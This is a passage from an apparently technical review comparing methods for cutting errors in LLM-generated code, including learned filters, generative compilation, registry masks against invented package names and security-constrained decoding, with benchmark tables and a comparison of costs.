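| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.5 → 2.6 | 61.0 → 62.3 | 6.7 → 0.0 | 85.0 → 86.7 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 3.9 → 1.8 | 61.0 → 61.8 | 13.3 → 3.3 | 75.0 → 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.0 → 10.5 | 50.4 → 52.2 | 16.7 → 13.3 | 78.3 → 80.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 38.6 → 11.0 | 39.9 → 53.9 | 13.3 → 3.3 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 17.1 → 15.4 | 51.3 → 50.4 | 45.0 → 16.7 | 53.3 → 71.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 13.2 → 12.7 | 54.8 → 53.1 | 21.7 → 15.0 | 68.3 → 71.7 |
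| Qwen 3.5 9B | 36.0 → 35.1 | 30.3 → 33.3 | 43.3 → 43.3 | 48.3 → 41.7 |

Adding generative compilation to ordinary repair lowered the average share of programs that failed to compile from 20.7% to 13.1%. The drop was statistically significant in 9 of the 14 comparisons. Some of the differences are only a few programs. Each figure for changed libraries comes from 30 tasks run twice, so Opus 4.8's improvement from 6.7% to zero was four programs.

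The early checks also save time. The combined method added 170% to the time per task, while ordinary repair added 283%. On average, the software detected an error a third of the way through the file, so the model didn't write the rest. The error messages were also shorter, listing an average of 5.5 errors instead of 13.8, because the model had written less code that depended on its mistake.

Qwen 3.5 9B, the smallest model, gained the least. It used all ten permitted early restarts in about 41% of tasks, compared with 2% for GPT 5.3 Codex. Weak models often repeated the same faulty beginning. Kim and colleagues' filter experiments use models about the size of Qwen 3.5 9B, but their sampler bans each rejected prefix, so the model can't repeat it word for word.

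The sealor is about 5,000 lines of Rust, less than half the size of the TypeScript type checker, while the compiler front end for the language it supports has about 600,000 lines. It needs only the text as the model produces it, so it works with models behind a company's API. An engineer still has to write a new sealor by hand for each new language.

### A list of every real name

Invented package names are simpler to check for, because a registry lists all the real ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use such a list in *PackMonitor*, a program that scans a model's output for `pip install`, the command that installs Python packages. It then masks every token that can't lead to one of 706,618 names from PyPI, the public registry for Python, and allows a space or line break only after a complete name.

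In tests, five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters invented between 3.3% and 8.4% of the packages they recommended. With PackMonitor they invented none, but generation took 7% to 28% longer. Fine-tuning was less effective. It reduced DeepSeek-Coder's rate on another set of questions from 16.1% to 2.7%, but lowered the model's score on a general coding benchmark from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor left that score unchanged, as expected, since the benchmark's tasks involve writing functions, not installation commands.

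The zero follows from the design, so it should hold for other models, but only for names after `pip install`. The software doesn't check a `requirements.txt` file, where many projects list their packages. It also doesn't ensure that the package is the right one. A model asked for Google's Protocol Buffers may start to write `google-protobuf`, which isn't on the list. If it has already produced `google-`, masking forces it to finish with another real name that starts that way. Liu and colleagues counted invented names and didn't measure how often the replacement was what the user needed.

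An attacker can also get an invented package name onto the list by registering it, and the check will accept the name after the list's next update. A company can avoid this by supplying its own list of approved packages. A learned filter against the invented name would keep blocking it after registration.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compared seven defences that don't mask against a registry. It tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Retrieval, which looks up related packages in the registry and adds them to the prompt, worked best overall. It lowered the average share of invented packages from 29.7% to 18.1% and had the lowest rate in 19 of 32 combinations of model and language, but it made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript. Having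 the model review its own answer and always choosing the most probable token each lowered the average to 25.6%.

The defences did much worse when the prompt asked for a package that doesn't exist. On these prompts, Mistral-7B, the best model under ordinary prompts, invented between 47% and 77% of its packages, depending on the language. Retrieval or self-review gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations, but that rate was often still above 50%. Methods that only adjust token probabilities did little, because they don't use information about which packages exist. A registry mask would block the invented name however the prompt was worded, but the model would then have to install something else.

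An incomplete list of real names does harm by rejecting valid ones. Djire and colleagues found that earlier studies had counted Python's built-in modules, such as `os` and `math`, as invented because PyPI doesn't list them, which raised the measured rate of invented names by up to 9.4 percentage points. A mask that applied the same list to import statements would block `import os`. A gap in a list of wrong names only lets a mistake through, but such lists always have gaps. In Churilov's study, the names that all the models invented covered less than half of the invented mentions.

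A complete list of legal names exists for some of the errors that PALLA tries to learn. The Torch-MLIR compiler contains the definitions of its operators, so a developer could extract the names and reject any other name after `torch.aten.`. This one rule would replace the softmax filter and work for all five models. A database engine can likewise list the columns of every table, which would show whether `results.status` is valid. A script can regenerate these lists whenever the compiler or the database changes. A learned filter has more to offer for TypeScript functions, because a program can define its own and no complete list exists in advance.

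### Code that compiles and is still insecure

A filter can enforce only what its checker tests. If a program builds a database query by pasting a user's input into it, an attacker may be able to insert commands. Such a program compiles in most languages, so PALLA would never learn a filter against it from a compiler. Type-constrained decoding and generative compilation have the same limit. Rust's compiler prevents many memory errors that cause security flaws in C, but it can't check whether a query is safe.

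Researchers have tried to enforce security during generation since at least 2024, when Fu, Baker and colleagues published *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*. This is difficult partly because an unfinished program often isn't insecure yet. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) gives the example of a program that has read untrusted input but not cleaned it. The program may still clean the input later, so a sound filter can't reject it yet. The paper favours models that generate the whole program together, such as diffusion models, because a checker can then examine all of it. Alternatively, a filter that only has to be distributionally sound could in principle reject the program early if the particular model almost never cleans its input later.

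Two other recent methods let a model judge the code. In co-decoding, a second model serving as a security expert influences the choice of each token. According to *CoGate* (2026), earlier versions followed the expert's preferences even where the expert was unreliable, and failed on kinds of vulnerability the expert hadn't seen. CoGate gives the expert influence only where it is reliable, which removed this failure in tests on six models. In *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (2026), the model rewrites vulnerable passages while generating the program. It must first copy out the passage, and a constraint ensures that the copy matches text already in the program. The method may work less well when a repair requires changes in several places.

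PALLA could learn from vulnerable programs if a security analyzer replaced the compiler as the checker. Kim and colleagues did something similar for summaries, with a leak detector as the checker. Program security is harder because the analyzers are less reliable. In the study by Lunghi and colleagues, applications that the analyzers flagged were no easier to attack than the rest. Filters learned from such warnings would reproduce the analyzer's mistakes, and a high catch rate would show only that the filters flagged the same programs as the analyzer.

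### Failed tool calls by agents

Kim and colleagues also suggest, but don't test, using learned filters with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other software. Agents often repeat the same malformed call. Some keep notes on past mistakes in their prompts, but Kim and colleagues object that these notes grow, take up space and become less useful over long tasks. A filter learned from the failed calls would take up no space in the prompt.

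Tool calls suit filters in that they are usually short, so restarting after a rejection wastes few tokens. But many malformed calls break a rule that the tool's developer has already written down. A tool's description normally gives the names and types of its arguments, and a grammar built from it prevents wrong argument names whichever model writes the call. Learned filters would be more useful for calls that fit the description but still fail, for instance because they use an option that the command doesn't have.

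Some calls also fail only because of temporary circumstances. Reading a file fails if the file doesn't exist yet, but the same call may succeed an hour later. A filter learned from the failure would then block a correct call. Before learning from an agent's failures, a developer would have to separate calls that can never work from calls that came too early. Switching models could also be a problem, since most of the verifiers Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested on function calls became much less accurate when the model changed.

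### Choosing a method

| Method | Labour per language | Labour per model | False rejections | Access needed | Errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned filters | A checker, learning prompts and a set of valid programs | Hundreds of samples and a run of PALLA, plus new tests after each change | At most 1% per filter in testing; unknown for whole sets | Next-token probabilities for CARS, otherwise streamed text | Errors the model often repeats |
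| Type-constrained decoding | 11,249 lines for part of TypeScript | None | 23% of Gemma-2-2B's compiling programs | Next-token probabilities | Syntax and types |
| Generative compilation | About 5,000 lines for Rust, plus the existing compiler | None | None by design; proved for a small version of Rust | Streamed text | Most compiler errors, but unknown names late |
| PackMonitor | A current list of names and a rule for spotting install commands | None | Real packages missing from the list | Next-token probabilities | Invented names after `pip install` |

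The published tests used different models, languages and tasks, so their results can't be used to rank these methods by how many working programs they produce, but they do show where each method is practical. If a complete list of legal names exists, using it is a better first step than learning a list of wrong ones. For a strong model that writes Rust and is accessed through an API, generative compilation is the better choice, because it explains the error to the model and doesn't depend on which mistakes that model tends to make.

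Learned filters are the better choice for a small model that runs on a developer's own machines, fails often and writes short programs in a language, such as MLIR, that has no partial-program checker. They also make sense when the real checker is too slow to run during generation or is unavailable then, because PALLA needs the checker only while learning the filter.

A learned filter can also complement generative compilation, which detects calls to unknown functions late. If a model keeps calling the same unknown function, the filter can stop the program at that call.
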